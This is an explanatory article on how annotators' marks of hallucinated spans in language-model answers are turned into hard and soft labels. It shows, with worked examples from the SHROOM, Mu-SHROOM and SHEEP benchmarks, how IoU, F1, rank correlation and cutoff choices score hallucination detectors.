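# Annotator agreement on hallucinated spans: hard labels, soft labels and the scoring of detectors

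## Hallucinated spans, hard labels and soft labels

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, sometimes write fluent statements that have no basis in fact or in the material supplied with the question, which researchers call hallucinations. To identify them, a person needs a reference to compare the text with, such as a document, an encyclopedia page or an image. A hallucination is then content in the model's output that the reference contradicts or does not support.

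Whether a span is hallucinated depends on the reference text, not on whether the span is true. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a source text about a man who can now buy a Nubian goat for his wife, Iran. A summary in which he buys a goat in Iran contradicts the source. A summary adding that the Nubian goat is a British breed is also a hallucination, even though the addition is correct, because nothing in the source supports it.

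A hallucinated span is a continuous stretch of hallucinated output, identified by its first and last character. Detectors are systems that predict which parts of an output are hallucinated, and researchers score them on benchmarks, fixed collections of outputs that people have already marked. Many benchmarks require only a verdict on the whole answer. In *Mycelium*, a study of how hallucination benchmarks differ, Belikova and Rykov (2026) note that whole-answer verdicts suit filtering and comparing models but do not show where an error is or how much of the answer it affects. If a ten-sentence answer has one wrong year, rejecting the answer discards nine good sentences, while a marked span gives an editor or another program four characters to check.

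Annotators read the output beside the reference and highlight whatever it does not support. CH-Wang's annotators looked for the smallest spans that would need changing to make the response consistent with its source. Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 3*, asked annotators to mark the minimum number of characters that would need editing or deleting, and to prefer content words (nouns, main verbs, adjectives) to function words such as "in" and "the". They described this as a rule of thumb and told annotators to use their judgement. Other instructions define what counts as an error. For answers about images, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, told annotators to treat a factual claim as a hallucination if it cannot be verified from the image, and to leave hedged wording such as "it looks like" unmarked.

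### Three kinds of disagreement

Careful annotators can still disagree when they follow instructions like these. Suppose the reference reads: "The lighthouse opened in 1874. The harbour church opened in 1902."

Annotators may disagree about presence, meaning whether there is an error at all. If the answer dates the lighthouse to the early 1870s and the correct year is 1874, one annotator may accept 1874 as early enough while another marks the phrase as an error.

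Annotators may agree that something is wrong but disagree about its boundaries. If an answer wrongly says that a lighthouse "opened in 1847", one annotator may mark "1847", another "in 1847" and a third the whole phrase. Belikova and Rykov describe some annotators marking the minimal erroneous phrase, some the complete factual unit around it, and some a still broader expression. Asking for the smallest correction does not always resolve the disagreement, because two corrections can be equally small. "The church is the older building" can be corrected by changing "church" to "lighthouse" or "older" to "newer".

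The third kind of disagreement is about the type of error. Suppose a model is shown a photograph of the lighthouse with a lightning rod on its roof, and it describes a weathervane. Two annotators both mark the word "weathervane", but one calls it an invention because the picture has no weathervane, while the other calls it a mischaracterization because the rod is there and the model described it wrongly.

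Mickus and colleagues measured agreement on presence, type and span separately in their image data, which is sensible because annotators can agree on one and disagree on another. Most labels used to score detectors record only whether a character was inside a span that someone marked, so they omit disagreements over type and don't distinguish disagreements over presence from those over boundaries.

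### From marks to labels

A benchmark has to combine several annotators' marks into a reference label, against which a detector's output is compared. A hard label classifies each character or word as hallucinated or not. Three common ways of deciding this amount to counting how many annotators marked it.

- Under the any-mark rule, a character counts as hallucinated if at least one annotator marked it.
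- Under the majority rule, more than half of the annotators must have marked it.
- Under the unanimity rule, all of them must have.

A soft label is the proportion of annotators who marked the character, from 0 to 1, not converted to a yes-or-no decision. For the three people who marked "opened in 1847", the labels are as follows.

| Text | Marked by | Any-mark | Majority | Unanimity | Soft label |
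|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "opened " | 1 of 3 | yes | no | no | 0.33 |
| "in " | 2 of 3 | yes | yes | no | 0.67 |
| "1847" | 3 of 3 | yes | yes | yes | 1.00 |

The hallucinated text is 14 characters long under the any-mark rule, 7 under the majority rule and 4 under unanimity. A stricter rule never gives a longer region, because text marked by every annotator is also marked by a majority, and text marked by a majority has at least one mark. Adding an annotator may enlarge the any-mark region and may shrink the unanimous one, but never the reverse. With two annotators, majority and unanimity are the same rule, since more than half of two is two.

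The majority rule is the usual compromise. CH-Wang and colleagues applied it to tokens (words or pieces of words), labelling a token as hallucinated when at least two of three annotators had included it. Under this rule, a sentence can end up with no hallucinated words even when every annotator thinks it is wrong. If two of four annotators mark "church" in "The church is the older building" and the other two mark "older", neither word is marked by more than half of them, so the majority label includes neither. The any-mark rule keeps both words, and the soft label gives each of them 0.5.

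Adjudication produces a hard label without counting votes. Either another person settles each disagreement or the annotators settle it by discussion. In *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), a multilingual benchmark that labels edited outputs, two native speakers of each language worked independently and then discussed their disagreements until they reached a final label. Discussion can catch a misreading that a vote would have preserved, but readers can't tell from the final label whether the annotators corrected a mistake or one of them simply gave way.

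Soft labels also have limits. They are coarse when there are few annotators. With three, a marked character can have only the values 0.33, 0.67 and 1.00, as *SKstars at SHROOM* (2026) notes of one such dataset. A proportion from three people is also a poor estimate of what a larger group would do. If each annotator independently has a probability p of marking a character, the standard error of the proportion among n annotators is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a character that half of all readers would mark, that is 0.29 with three annotators and 0.14 with twelve. A soft label of 0.33 may therefore reflect a real minority view, one person's slip, or chance in which annotators were assigned. It also doesn't show whether one annotator saw an error that the others missed or marked a wider span around an error that they all saw.

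Averaging the annotators' yes-or-no marks gives the proportion used as the soft label. Applying a threshold to that proportion gives any of the counted hard labels: above 0 for any-mark, above 0.5 for majority, and exactly 1 for unanimity. The proportion can't be recovered from one aggregated hard label, since a majority "yes" from five annotators could have been three, four or five votes, and a "no" could have been none, one or two. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) makes the same point about language models used as annotators, where the hard label is a fixed reduction of the model's probabilities and drops how strongly it preferred one category to another. Proportions also lose information about who marked what. Two characters at 0.33 may have been marked by the same person or by two different people, and this can only be determined from the individual marks.

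### Three measures

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of characters marked by both the detector and the reference label, divided by the number marked by either. If the detector marks "1847" and the reference label is "in 1847", they share 4 of 7 characters, so IoU is 0.57.

F1 is the harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), of precision (P), the share of the detector's marks that are right, and recall (R), the share of the reference that the detector found. In the same example, precision is 4/4, recall is 4/7 and F1 is 8/11, or 0.73. The score also depends on the unit counted. F1 is 0.67 over words, since the detector found one of two, and 0 over whole spans that must match exactly.

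On a single item, character IoU and character F1 carry the same information. Let the detector mark A characters and the reference B characters, with I in common. Then P = I/A and R = I/B, which gives F1 = 2I/(A + B). The union contains A + B − I characters, so IoU = I/(A + B − I). Divide top and bottom by A + B, and I/(A + B) is half of F1:

IoU = (F1/2) / (1 − F1/2) = F1/(2 − F1).

For an F1 of 8/11, the formula gives 8/14, which is the 4/7 found above. The result always increases with F1, so the two measures always rank two detectors in the same order on a single item.

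Averaged over many items, F1 and IoU can rank detectors differently because the relationship between them is not linear. Suppose one detector gets a first answer exactly right and misses a second completely, so it averages 0.50 on both measures. Another detector has an F1 of 0.60 on each answer, and therefore an IoU of 0.43 on each. The second detector has the higher average F1 but the lower average IoU, because IoU gives partial overlap a lower score than F1 does. When Belikova and Rykov scored individual annotators against the majority of their colleagues on one English dataset, average F1 was 0.653 and average IoU was 0.561, whereas converting the average F1 directly to IoU would give 0.485.

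Neither measure is defined when the annotators and the detector both mark nothing, because the union is then empty. Benchmarks have to add a rule for answers in which the annotators marked nothing. Commonly, the detector scores 1 if it also marks nothing and 0 if it marks anything.

The measure for soft labels is a rank correlation, Spearman's ρ. It replaces the detector's probabilities and the soft labels by their ranks and computes the correlation between the ranks, from −1 for reversed order to 1 for the same order. If four characters have the soft labels 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, and a detector assigns them 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the order is identical and ρ is 1. If the detector swaps its last two values, ρ falls to 0.8. Since only order counts, the detector is not penalized for assigning 0.4 to a character that everybody marked. With a cutoff of 0.5 for hard predictions, however, the same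 detector marks no characters and its IoU is 0. When either list is constant, there is no order to compare and ρ is undefined, so this measure too needs a special rule for empty answers.

### Where soft labels came from

The case for keeping the proportions is older than the interest in hallucination. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) disputed the assumption that each example in an annotated dataset has one correct interpretation. Their annotators read medical sentences and chose the relation that each expressed between two terms. On a sentence about gadolinium agents and a disease seen in patients who had received them, some annotators chose "cause" and others "side effect", and both readings looked reasonable. Aroyo and Welty argued that such disagreement is informative because it can show that a sentence is vague, that the categories overlap or that a worker is careless. They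 therefore recorded how many workers chose each relation for each sentence. They did not trust every vote equally, and they flagged workers who consistently disagreed with the crowd and with one another. They also found that the distribution of answers stabilized only at about 15 workers per sentence, many more than most span benchmarks can pay for.

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) gave the phenomenon its current name. Plank preferred "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right, and kept "error" for differences caused by things like lapses of attention. Plank considered the problem of telling variation from error largely overlooked, and urged researchers to release each annotator's labels and to evaluate against soft labels as well as hard ones. Plank also found that most papers proposing methods for learning from variation still tested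 them against a single hard label. The habit of treating disagreement as noise has persisted, and Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) devoted a literature review to what they call the "consensus trap".

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows most clearly what goes wrong with a hard label. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. If people split 60 to 40 on every item, a classifier that reproduces those proportions exactly puts 0.6 on the majority answer. Judged by majority vote, its accuracy is 1.0 but its confidence is 0.6, so the standard test reports a calibration error of 0.4. To score well, it would have to put more than 0.6 on the majority answer, which would misrepresent how the annotators split.

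Baan and colleagues checked this on a dataset with 100 judgements per item about whether one sentence follows from another. The ideal classifier had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary language model. A standard correction cut RoBERTa's error to 0.03, but its average distance from the human proportions fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The dataset's makers had picked items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so the effect would be smaller on a typical collection, but the same reasoning applies wherever people disagree.

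The idea reached hallucination benchmarks with SHROOM, a 2024 contest in which teams ran their detectors on the same data. Mickus, Zosa and colleagues (*SemEval-2024 Task 6*, 2024) collected 4,000 outputs from systems that translate, paraphrase or define words, and five annotators judged whether each output as a whole was a hallucination. The organisers published both the majority label and the proportion of annotators who said yes. They scored detectors by accuracy on the majority label and by Spearman's ρ on the proportion, partly to find out whether hallucination is all-or-nothing or a matter of degree.

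Annotators were split on about 30% of the items. In one case, they disagreed over whether "cigarette" covers anything a person can smoke or means tobacco by default. The best systems misclassified 15 to 19% of items. A detector that got every clear case right and guessed at random on the contested 30% would misclassify about 15% of all items, so the best systems may have been doing roughly that, though the totals alone are not enough to prove it. The organisers also treated the 30% figure with caution, since five annotators are few and a larger pool might have shown more consensus.

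For most teams, the choice of label made little difference. Rankings by accuracy, which uses the hard labels, and by ρ, which uses the soft labels, were closely correlated, at 0.91 and 0.95 in the contest's two tracks. One exception was an entry in the track where teams could not use the model behind the outputs. Its accuracy of 0.684 was below the organisers' baseline of 0.697, but its ρ of 0.674 was far above the baseline's 0.403. SHROOM's 2025 successor, Mu-SHROOM, applied both labels to individual characters.

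## One answer marked by three people and scored in several ways

The effect of labelling individual characters is easiest to see in a short answer. Mickus and colleagues print one, with every annotator's marks, as the sample item of SHEEP, their dataset of 20,000 answers to questions about images. At least three people marked each answer. The question, in French, asks what the black sheep in a photograph is doing. A vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) replies that the black sheep is grazing on the grass, that one can see its head tilted downwards, and that this indicates it is busy grazing in the surrounding green lawn.

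The answer is 168 characters long. The dataset counts characters from 0 and records each span as the position of its first character and the position just after its last. Annotator 1 marked 3–14, 31–46, 48–89 and 109–132. Annotator 2 marked 3–46 and 64–132, and annotator 3 marked the whole answer, 0–168. Together, the span boundaries divide the text into ten pieces.

| French text | Translation | Characters | Annotators who marked it | Soft label |
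|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Le " | The | 3 | 3 | 0.33 |
| "mouton noir" | black sheep | 11 | 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 |
| " est en train de " | is in the middle of | 17 | 2, 3 | 0.67 |
| "brouter l'herbe" | grazing on the grass | 15 | 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 |
| ". " | (full stop and space) | 2 | 3 | 0.33 |
| "On peut voir sa " | One can see its | 16 | 1, 3 | 0.67 |
| "tête inclinée vers le bas" | head tilted downwards | 25 | 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 |
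| ", ce qui indique qu'" | which indicates that | 20 | 2, 3 | 0.67 |
| "il est occupé à pâturer" | it is busy grazing | 23 | 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 |
| " dans la pelouse verte environnante." | in the surrounding green lawn | 36 | 3 | 0.33 |

All three annotators marked 74 characters, two marked 53 and one marked 41.

The annotators agreed on more than these counts suggest. Each found a hallucination and classified every span they marked as an invention, the type for things absent from the image. All three marked "mouton noir", so the photograph probably contains no black sheep. The question comes from HaloQuest, a collection that deliberately includes questions with false premises.

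Most of the disagreement is about boundaries. Annotator 1 skipped connecting words such as "est en train de", and annotator 2 included them in each span. Annotator 3 marked everything, which is reasonable if nothing in a description of a sheep that isn't there is worth keeping. The last phrase is harder to classify because the photograph may well show a green lawn. If it does, annotators 1 and 2 left the phrase unmarked because it is true, and the disagreement is about whether it contains an error at all. The phrase gets a soft label of 0.33 whether the disagreement is about boundaries or about the error itself.

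Annotators agreed more on the black-sheep answer than on most of SHEEP. Only one annotator marked 24% of the answer's marked characters. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues, 2026), which describes one team's entry in a contest held on SHEEP, puts this figure at 80 to 86% across the dataset's four languages. The majority region therefore covers 76% of the any-mark region in this answer but only 14 to 20% in SHEEP overall, so the choice of rule matters more for the whole dataset than it does here.

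### Four detectors, three rules

Four hypothetical detectors check the answer. P marks the same 90 characters as annotator 1, Q marks the same 111 characters as annotator 2, and R marks all 168. These three assign a probability of 1 to the characters they mark and 0 to the rest. S outputs the soft labels multiplied by 0.4, so its probabilities are 0.40 where three annotators marked, 0.27 where two did and 0.13 where one did. S uses a cutoff of 0.5 to turn these into yes-or-no marks.

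| Detector | IoU, unanimity | IoU, majority | IoU, any-mark | ρ | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (annotator 1's marks) | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.136 |
| Q (annotator 2's marks) | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.094 |
| R (everything) | 0.44 | 0.76 | 1.00 | undefined | 0.144 |
| S (soft labels × 0.4) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.219 |

In each comparison for P, Q and R, one region contains the other, so the IoU is the smaller region's length divided by the larger's. Under unanimity, the reference label is the 74 characters that everyone marked. P, Q and R each contain all of them, so they score 74/90, 74/111 and 74/168. Since annotator 3 marked the whole answer, anything that annotator 1 or 2 marked has at least two votes. P and Q therefore lie inside the majority region of 127 characters and score 90/127 and 111/127, while R scores 127/168. Under the any-mark rule,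 the reference label is the whole answer, so each detector's score is the share of the answer that it marked.

P comes first under unanimity, Q under majority and R under any-mark. Benchmarks use different rules. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) explains that *SemEval-2025 Task 3*, the Mu-SHROOM contest, used the majority rule, so Q would win there. SHROOM-Visions, the 2026 contest on SHEEP, uses the any-mark rule, so R would win there with a perfect score without using the image or the question. R would do badly on most other answers, where the annotators marked much less of the text.

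S scores 0 under every rule only because its highest probability, 0.40, is below the cutoff. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the contest's IoU so that every character with a predicted probability above 0 counts as marked. Under that definition, S marks the whole answer and scores 1.00, the same as R.

### Order and level

Spearman's ρ compares ranks. In the reference, the 41 characters with a soft label of 0.33 share ranks 1 to 41, so each gets the average, 21. The 53 characters at 0.67 each get 68, and the 74 at 1.00 each get 131.5. S puts the characters in the same three groups in the same order, so its ranks are identical and its ρ is 1, as it would be even with a multiplier of 0.004.

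Mean squared error is the squared difference between the detector's probability and the soft label, averaged over all characters. S is 0.60 too low on the characters that everyone marked, 0.40 too low on those with two votes and 0.20 too low on those with one. Averaging the squares of these errors (0.36, 0.16 and 0.04) over the 74, 53 and 41 characters in the three groups gives 0.219, the worst score in the table. Most of this error arises because S's probabilities are too low on average. Their mean is 0.29, while the annotators' is 0.73, and the square of that gap is 0.193. The remaining 0.026 arises because S's probabilities vary less between characters than the soft labels do.

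Squared error is sensitive to level because it is lowest, on average, when the detector reports the true probability. If a character's true proportion is p and the detector outputs x, the squared error against p is (x − p)², which increases as x moves away from p.

The two measures also order P and Q differently, because of the 53 characters at 0.67. P marks 16 of them and Q marks 37. So many characters have full agreement that those at 0.67 have a rank of 68, below the average of 84.5, and marking them lowers Q's correlation. Squared error depends on the value itself, and 0.67 is closer to 1 than to 0. Marking such a character gives an error of 0.11, while leaving it unmarked gives 0.44, so Q has the lower error because it marks more of them.

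S has a perfect ρ but is badly calibrated, so ρ is not a test of calibration, though contest papers sometimes describe it as one. Vázquez and colleagues write that the correlation score in SHROOM-Visions rewards "well-calibrated confidence profiles", and *Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions* (Kulakov, Solikhov and Bondarenko, 2026) calls the score "confidence calibration".

Real detectors have S's fault too. *SKstars at SHROOM-Visions* (Athar, Ahsan and Jung, 2026) combined two models with almost the same IoU on 50 development answers, 0.513 and 0.509. The larger model assigned a probability of 1.0 to 98.8% of its spans, and the smaller one assigned a probability of 0.33 to 93.9% of its spans. The choice of value barely affects ρ, because a detector that assigns one value to everything it marks has the same ρ whatever that value is. If P assigned 0.33 instead of 1 to its 90 characters, its ρ would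 stay at 0.85, but its squared error would rise from 0.136 to 0.331.

Ehsan and colleagues scored five models on both order, using ρ, and level, using the mean absolute difference from the annotators' proportions instead of the mean squared difference. On inventions, a Gemma-4 model with six worked examples in its prompt had the best ρ, 0.338, just ahead of a fine-tuned Gemma-4 at 0.335. But the first model's probabilities were off by 0.498 on average, against 0.332 for the fine-tuned model. The first model had the best ρ on three of the five types of hallucination but the largest error of any model on all five, which a ranking by ρ alone would not show.

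Squared error can also be misleading. A detector that assigned 0.73 to every character of the black-sheep answer would have an error of 0.072, lower than that of any detector in the table, although it would only get the average right and give no indication of where the hallucinations are. Like R, it is constant, so its ρ is undefined.

In SHROOM-Visions, as Vázquez and colleagues describe it, a detector with an undefined ρ scores 1 if it agrees with the reference about whether the answer contains any hallucination, and 0 otherwise. They intended this rule for empty answers. Taken literally, it also gives R a 1, because R and the annotators all report a hallucination. R then ties with S, which orders the answer perfectly. If the rule required both lists to be constant, R would score 0.

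S ranks the characters in the right order, so a better cutoff would fix its hard predictions. A cutoff of 0.3 would mark exactly the 74 characters that all three annotators marked, 0.2 the 127 with a majority, and 0.1 all 168, each giving an IoU of 1.00 under the corresponding rule. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves more generally that, for the family of measures that includes F1, a score that ranks cases in order of their true probabilities can reach the best possible result with a suitable cutoff.

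The repair works only if the distortion is the same in every answer. SHROOM-Visions computes ρ separately for each answer and then averages, so a detector could multiply the soft labels by 0.4 in the black-sheep answer and by 1 in another and still have a perfect ρ. Recovering the unanimous text would then require a cutoff above 0.27 and no higher than 0.40 in the black-sheep answer, but above 0.67 in the other, so no single cutoff would work for both.

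### When marking one more character raises IoU

A cutoff of 0.5 is usually too high for IoU. It seems natural for a yes-or-no decision because it marks whatever is more likely than not to be hallucinated.

Suppose that a detector has marked part of an answer. Let I be the expected number of characters in the intersection of its marks with the reference label, let U be the expected number in the union, and let J = I/U be the IoU that it achieves. One more character has probability p of being in the reference label. If the detector marks it:

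- The intersection grows by one character if the character is in the reference label, so its expected size becomes I + p.
- The union grows only if the character is not in the reference label, because the union already contains every reference character, marked or missed. Its expected size becomes U + 1 − p.

Marking the character raises the ratio when

(I + p) / (U + 1 − p) > I / U.

Multiplying out and cancelling the common term leaves pU > (1 − p)I. Dividing by U and by 1 − p gives p/(1 − p) > J, which is the same as

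p > J / (1 + J).

At J = 0.5 the cutoff is one third. Suppose the expected intersection is 40 characters and the expected union is 80. Marking a ten-character phrase with p = 0.4 raises the ratio to 44/86, or 0.512, even though the phrase is more likely to be correct than hallucinated. With p = 0.3, marking it lowers the ratio to 43/87, or 0.494. A J of about 0.5 is realistic for current detectors, since the best average IoU across the four languages of SHROOM-Visions was 0.51. The cutoff is 0.17 for a weak detector (J = 0.2) and 0.44 for a strong one (J = 0.8), and it reaches one half only when J is 1.

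Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved the matching result for F1. A classifier with calibrated probabilities maximizes F1 by marking every case whose probability is at least half of the best F1 it can achieve. This cutoff equals the one for J, because F1 = 2J/(1 + J) and half of that is J/(1 + J). *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives the same cutoff by setting the derivative of F1 to zero.

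The same problem arises in image segmentation, where programs label pixels instead of characters and F1 is called Dice. *Marginal Thresholding in Noisy Image Segmentation* (2023) cites experiments in which a common cutoff of one half gave worse Dice scores than the programs could have reached. It also points out that nobody knows the best cutoff in advance. The best cutoff depends on J, and J depends on which characters the detector marks, so in practice developers try several cutoffs on data they have set aside.

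S's poor calibration would do harm here. The formula requires true probabilities, and S's are only 0.4 times the true values, so a developer who applied a cutoff of one third to S would mark only the text that all three annotators had marked. Training can also make a detector mark more text. Kulakov and colleagues trained one output of their system on the soft labels and another on yes-or-no labels. For the yes-or-no output, they weighted missed characters at 0.7 and false marks at 0.3.

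Lipton and colleagues note that, with this cutoff, the decision about one case depends on the other cases scored with it. A case with a probability of 0.1 is worth marking if it is the most probable one in its batch. In a large batch where all the others have a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is close to two thirds, so the same case falls short of the cutoff of one third. They also prove that a classifier which cannot tell cases apart does best by marking all of them, as R does. They consider this undesirable because, in their case study on assigning 26,853 subject labels to medical articles, it led the classifier to predict rare labels frequently, precisely when it had lost the features it needed to recognize them.

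The probability p that a character is in the reference label depends on the aggregation rule. Suppose that each of three annotators independently marks a character with probability q. The character is in the any-mark label with probability 1 − (1 − q)³, in the majority label with probability 3q² − 2q³, and in the unanimity label with probability q³. When J is 0.5, a detector should mark the character if p exceeds one third, which requires q to be above 0.13 under the any-mark rule, 0.39 under the majority rule and 0.69 under the unanimity rule. The detector should therefore mark text that one reader in seven would object to under the any-mark rule, but leave text unmarked that two readers in three would object to under the unanimity rule.

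The derivation is approximate because it maximizes the ratio of the expected intersection to the expected union, whereas a benchmark averages the IoU of each answer, so the quantity to maximize is the expected ratio. The two are close when an answer contains many uncertain pieces whose outcomes largely even out, but they can differ when it contains only one. Suppose an answer has only one phrase that anyone might mark, and the reference label contains all of it with probability p and is otherwise empty. A detector's expected score is p if it marks the phrase and 1 − p if it marks nothing, because an empty prediction scores 1 when the reference is also empty, so the correct cutoff for that answer is one half after all.

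### How far to trust a proportion from three people

The soft labels are rough estimates of the share of all readers who would mark each character, although the scoring so far has treated them as the truth. For a character that half of all readers would mark, going from 3 annotators to 11 only cuts the standard error from 0.29 to 0.15. A detector that output the exact share, 0.5, would have an expected squared error of 0.083 against the soft labels of three people, which is not far below Q's 0.094. Part of any detector's error therefore comes from noise in the labels, so improving the detector cannot remove it.

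Hard labels are no more reliable. Suppose that 60% of all readers would mark a character, so the majority label should be "yes". With three annotators, the label is wrongly "no" whenever at most one of them marks the character, which has a probability of 0.4³ + 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.352, or about 35%. Using 11 annotators takes almost four times the work and only reduces the error rate to 25%.

Under the any-mark rule, the number of annotators changes what the label means. A character that one reader in five would mark has a 49% chance of being in the any-mark label with three annotators and a 91% chance with 11. Two benchmarks with the same instructions and the same rule would have different reference labels just because one had more annotators.

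All of these figures assume that the annotators mark independently. People with the same training may make the same choices, and SHEEP's annotators, mostly European university students, attended a briefing and shared a page of frequently asked questions. If the marks of any two annotators have correlation c, the variance of the proportion is 1 + (n − 1)c times its value under independence. With c = 0.2, the standard error at p = 0.5 rises from 0.29 to 0.34 for three annotators and from 0.15 to 0.26 for 11. Adding annotators then reduces the error much less, and no panel size would bring it below 0.22.

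One annotator's habits affect the whole text at once, so the 168 characters of the black-sheep answer are not 168 separate samples. If annotator 3, who marked everything, were replaced by someone who marked exactly what annotator 1 did, the majority region would shrink from 127 characters to the 90 that P marks. P's IoU under the majority rule would rise from 0.71 to 1.00, and Q's would fall from 0.87 to 0.58. The any-mark region would shrink to 127 characters, and Q would replace R in first place under that rule, with 0.87 to R's 0.76.

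## Mu-SHROOM: a majority label and a proportion for the same text

Mu-SHROOM, the 2025 successor to SHROOM, was a contest to find the hallucinated characters in answers written in 14 languages. The organisers, Vázquez and colleagues, collected 38 open-weight models' answers to factual questions. At least three annotators checked each answer against Wikipedia and marked the fewest characters that would need editing to correct it. The contest drew 43 teams and 2,618 submissions.

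Teams had little labelled data to learn from. *LCTeam at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hailemariam, Maldonado Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) lists about 50 labelled answers for development and about 150 for the final test in each of ten languages. Basque, Catalan, Czech and Farsi had about 100 test answers each and none for development. The 3,351 training answers, in four languages, were unlabelled. The data also did not include the relevant Wikipedia text, so a team that wanted a reference had to find one.

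Hailemariam and colleagues also give a real item with its labels. Asked when the Swedish Navy was founded, a model answered, "The Swedish navy was founded in 1625." The proportions in the labels are all multiples of one eleventh, which suggests 11 annotators.

| Text | Marked by | Soft label | Hard label (majority) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Swedish navy " | 1 of 11 | 0.09 | no |
| "was founded in " | 2 of 11 | 0.18 | no |
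| "1625" | 11 of 11 | 1.00 | yes |

No annotator marked the full stop or the space that seems to precede the answer in the data. The simplest explanation is that one person marked the whole sentence, another marked "was founded in 1625" and nine marked only the year.

### Two scores for each answer

For each answer, a team could submit a list of hallucinated spans and a list of spans with probabilities. To calculate the official IoU, the scorer compares the first list with the majority label for each answer and averages the results within a language. An answer scores 1 if neither the list nor the majority label contains any spans. For ρ, the other official score, the scorer correlates the second list with the soft labels for each answer and averages the correlations.

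Vázquez and colleagues wanted both scores because they reflect different views of what a detector should do. Using IoU assumes that there is a consensus about which characters are hallucinated and that a detector should find it. Using ρ assumes that a detector should match the variation among people, giving higher probabilities to text that more of them would mark.

The navy answer suits the first view, since all 11 annotators found the same error. Another answer in the English development data suits the second. Asked what Petra van Staveren won a gold medal for, a model replied that "Petra van Stoveren" had won "a silver medal in the 2008 Summer Olympics in Beijing, China". She won gold in the 100 metres breaststroke at Los Angeles in 1984. Creo, Cerezo-Costas and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Local*, list four ways to mark the reply:

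- "Stoveren", because the name is misspelled
- "silver", because the question mentions a gold medal
- "2008 Summer Olympics in Beijing, China", because these were the wrong Games
- the whole answer, because the question asks what she won the medal for and the answer never says

Suppose that four annotators each choose a different reading. The first three readings don't overlap, and the fourth covers everything, so the 52 characters in the first three get a soft label of 0.5 and the other 32 get 0.25. No character has more than half of the votes, so the majority label is empty. A detector that marks nothing has an IoU of 1 and one that marks "silver" has an IoU of 0, although all four annotators thought the answer was wrong. The soft labels still distinguish the 52 characters from the other 32.

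Annotators told to mark as little as possible have a reason not to mark the whole reply, but they still have to choose whether to correct the medal to match the Games or the reverse. Creo and colleagues concluded that inconsistent marking had added noise to their scores.

The official ranking used IoU, with ρ only to break ties. Two teams' average IoUs over 150 answers are rarely identical, so ρ had almost no influence on who won. Later reports of the results can also omit ρ. ODESIA's *Mu-SHROOM, the Multilingual Shared Task on Hallucinations and Related Observable Overgeneration Mistakes*, a results page on a portal of the Spanish university UNED, gives IoU as the ranking metric and lists the teams by it.

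### What the conversions lose

Some detectors produce only marks and others only probabilities, so the organisers supplied default conversions that let every submission have both scores. Marks become probabilities of 1 inside the marked spans and 0 elsewhere. When a detector produces only probabilities, every character with a probability above 0.5 is marked.

Converting marks to probabilities gives every character a 1 or a 0, so a detector can't rank the marked characters among themselves, or the unmarked ones. On the navy answer, a detector that marks exactly "1625" has a perfect IoU. After conversion, it has a probability of 1 on four characters and 0 on the other 34, but the soft labels have four levels, so its ρ is only 0.58. On the black-sheep answer from SHEEP, a detector that reproduced the majority label exactly would have a ρ of 0.80. A team that submits only marks therefore usually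 can't reach a ρ of 1, whichever characters it marks.

It is debatable whether the navy detector should lose 0.42. The loss comes entirely from text that at most two of 11 people marked. To avoid it, the detector would have to predict that a person who marks too much is more likely to include "was founded in" than "The Swedish navy", which depends on how people highlight text and has little to do with the founding of the navy.

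Marking only the characters whose probability is above one half discards how far each probability is from that threshold. Characters at 0.51 and 0.99 are both marked, and characters at 0.49 and 0 are both unmarked. A detector whose probabilities are all below one half marks no characters, as happened with the hypothetical detector S, whose highest value was 0.40.

Two teams found that a cutoff other than 0.5 worked better for their systems, one lower and one higher. In *ATLANTIS at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Kobus, Lancelot and colleagues (2025), the Airbus team, trained a small model to classify each token. Its probabilities were generally too low, and lowering the cutoff raised its IoU. In *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi (2025) used one large language model to propose spans and three others to give each span a probability, then averaged the probabilities. They settled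 on a cutoff of 0.7 because 0.5 let in too many false marks and 0.8 missed subtle errors.

For a detector with accurate probabilities and an IoU of about 0.6, the rule p > J/(1 + J) gives a cutoff of 0.38. Hikal and colleagues needed a cutoff nearly twice as high, which suggests that their models overstated how likely each span was to be an error. They chose it by comparing precision and recall on the development data, so it may not be the best cutoff for IoU, but they placed first in Arabic and Basque with it.

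### How far the annotators agreed

Agreement differed greatly between languages. On the test sets, Vázquez and colleagues report 0.49 for English, 0.51 for Spanish, 0.58 for Chinese and 0.87 for Italian, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement.

Part of the difference is arithmetic. The natural way to extend IoU from two annotators to a group is to divide the number of characters that everyone marked by the number that anyone marked:

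agreement = (characters marked by all) / (characters marked by at least one).

Each new annotator can lower this ratio, by shrinking the numerator or enlarging the denominator, but can never raise it. For the 11 people who marked the navy answer, the ratio is 4/36, or 0.11, because one of them marked the whole sentence. If only three of the 11 had marked it, there would be a 51% chance that all three had marked just the year, which gives a ratio of 1.00. The average over every possible trio is 0.59, so using all 11 annotators instead of three lowers measured agreement on the same answer from 0.59 to 0.11.

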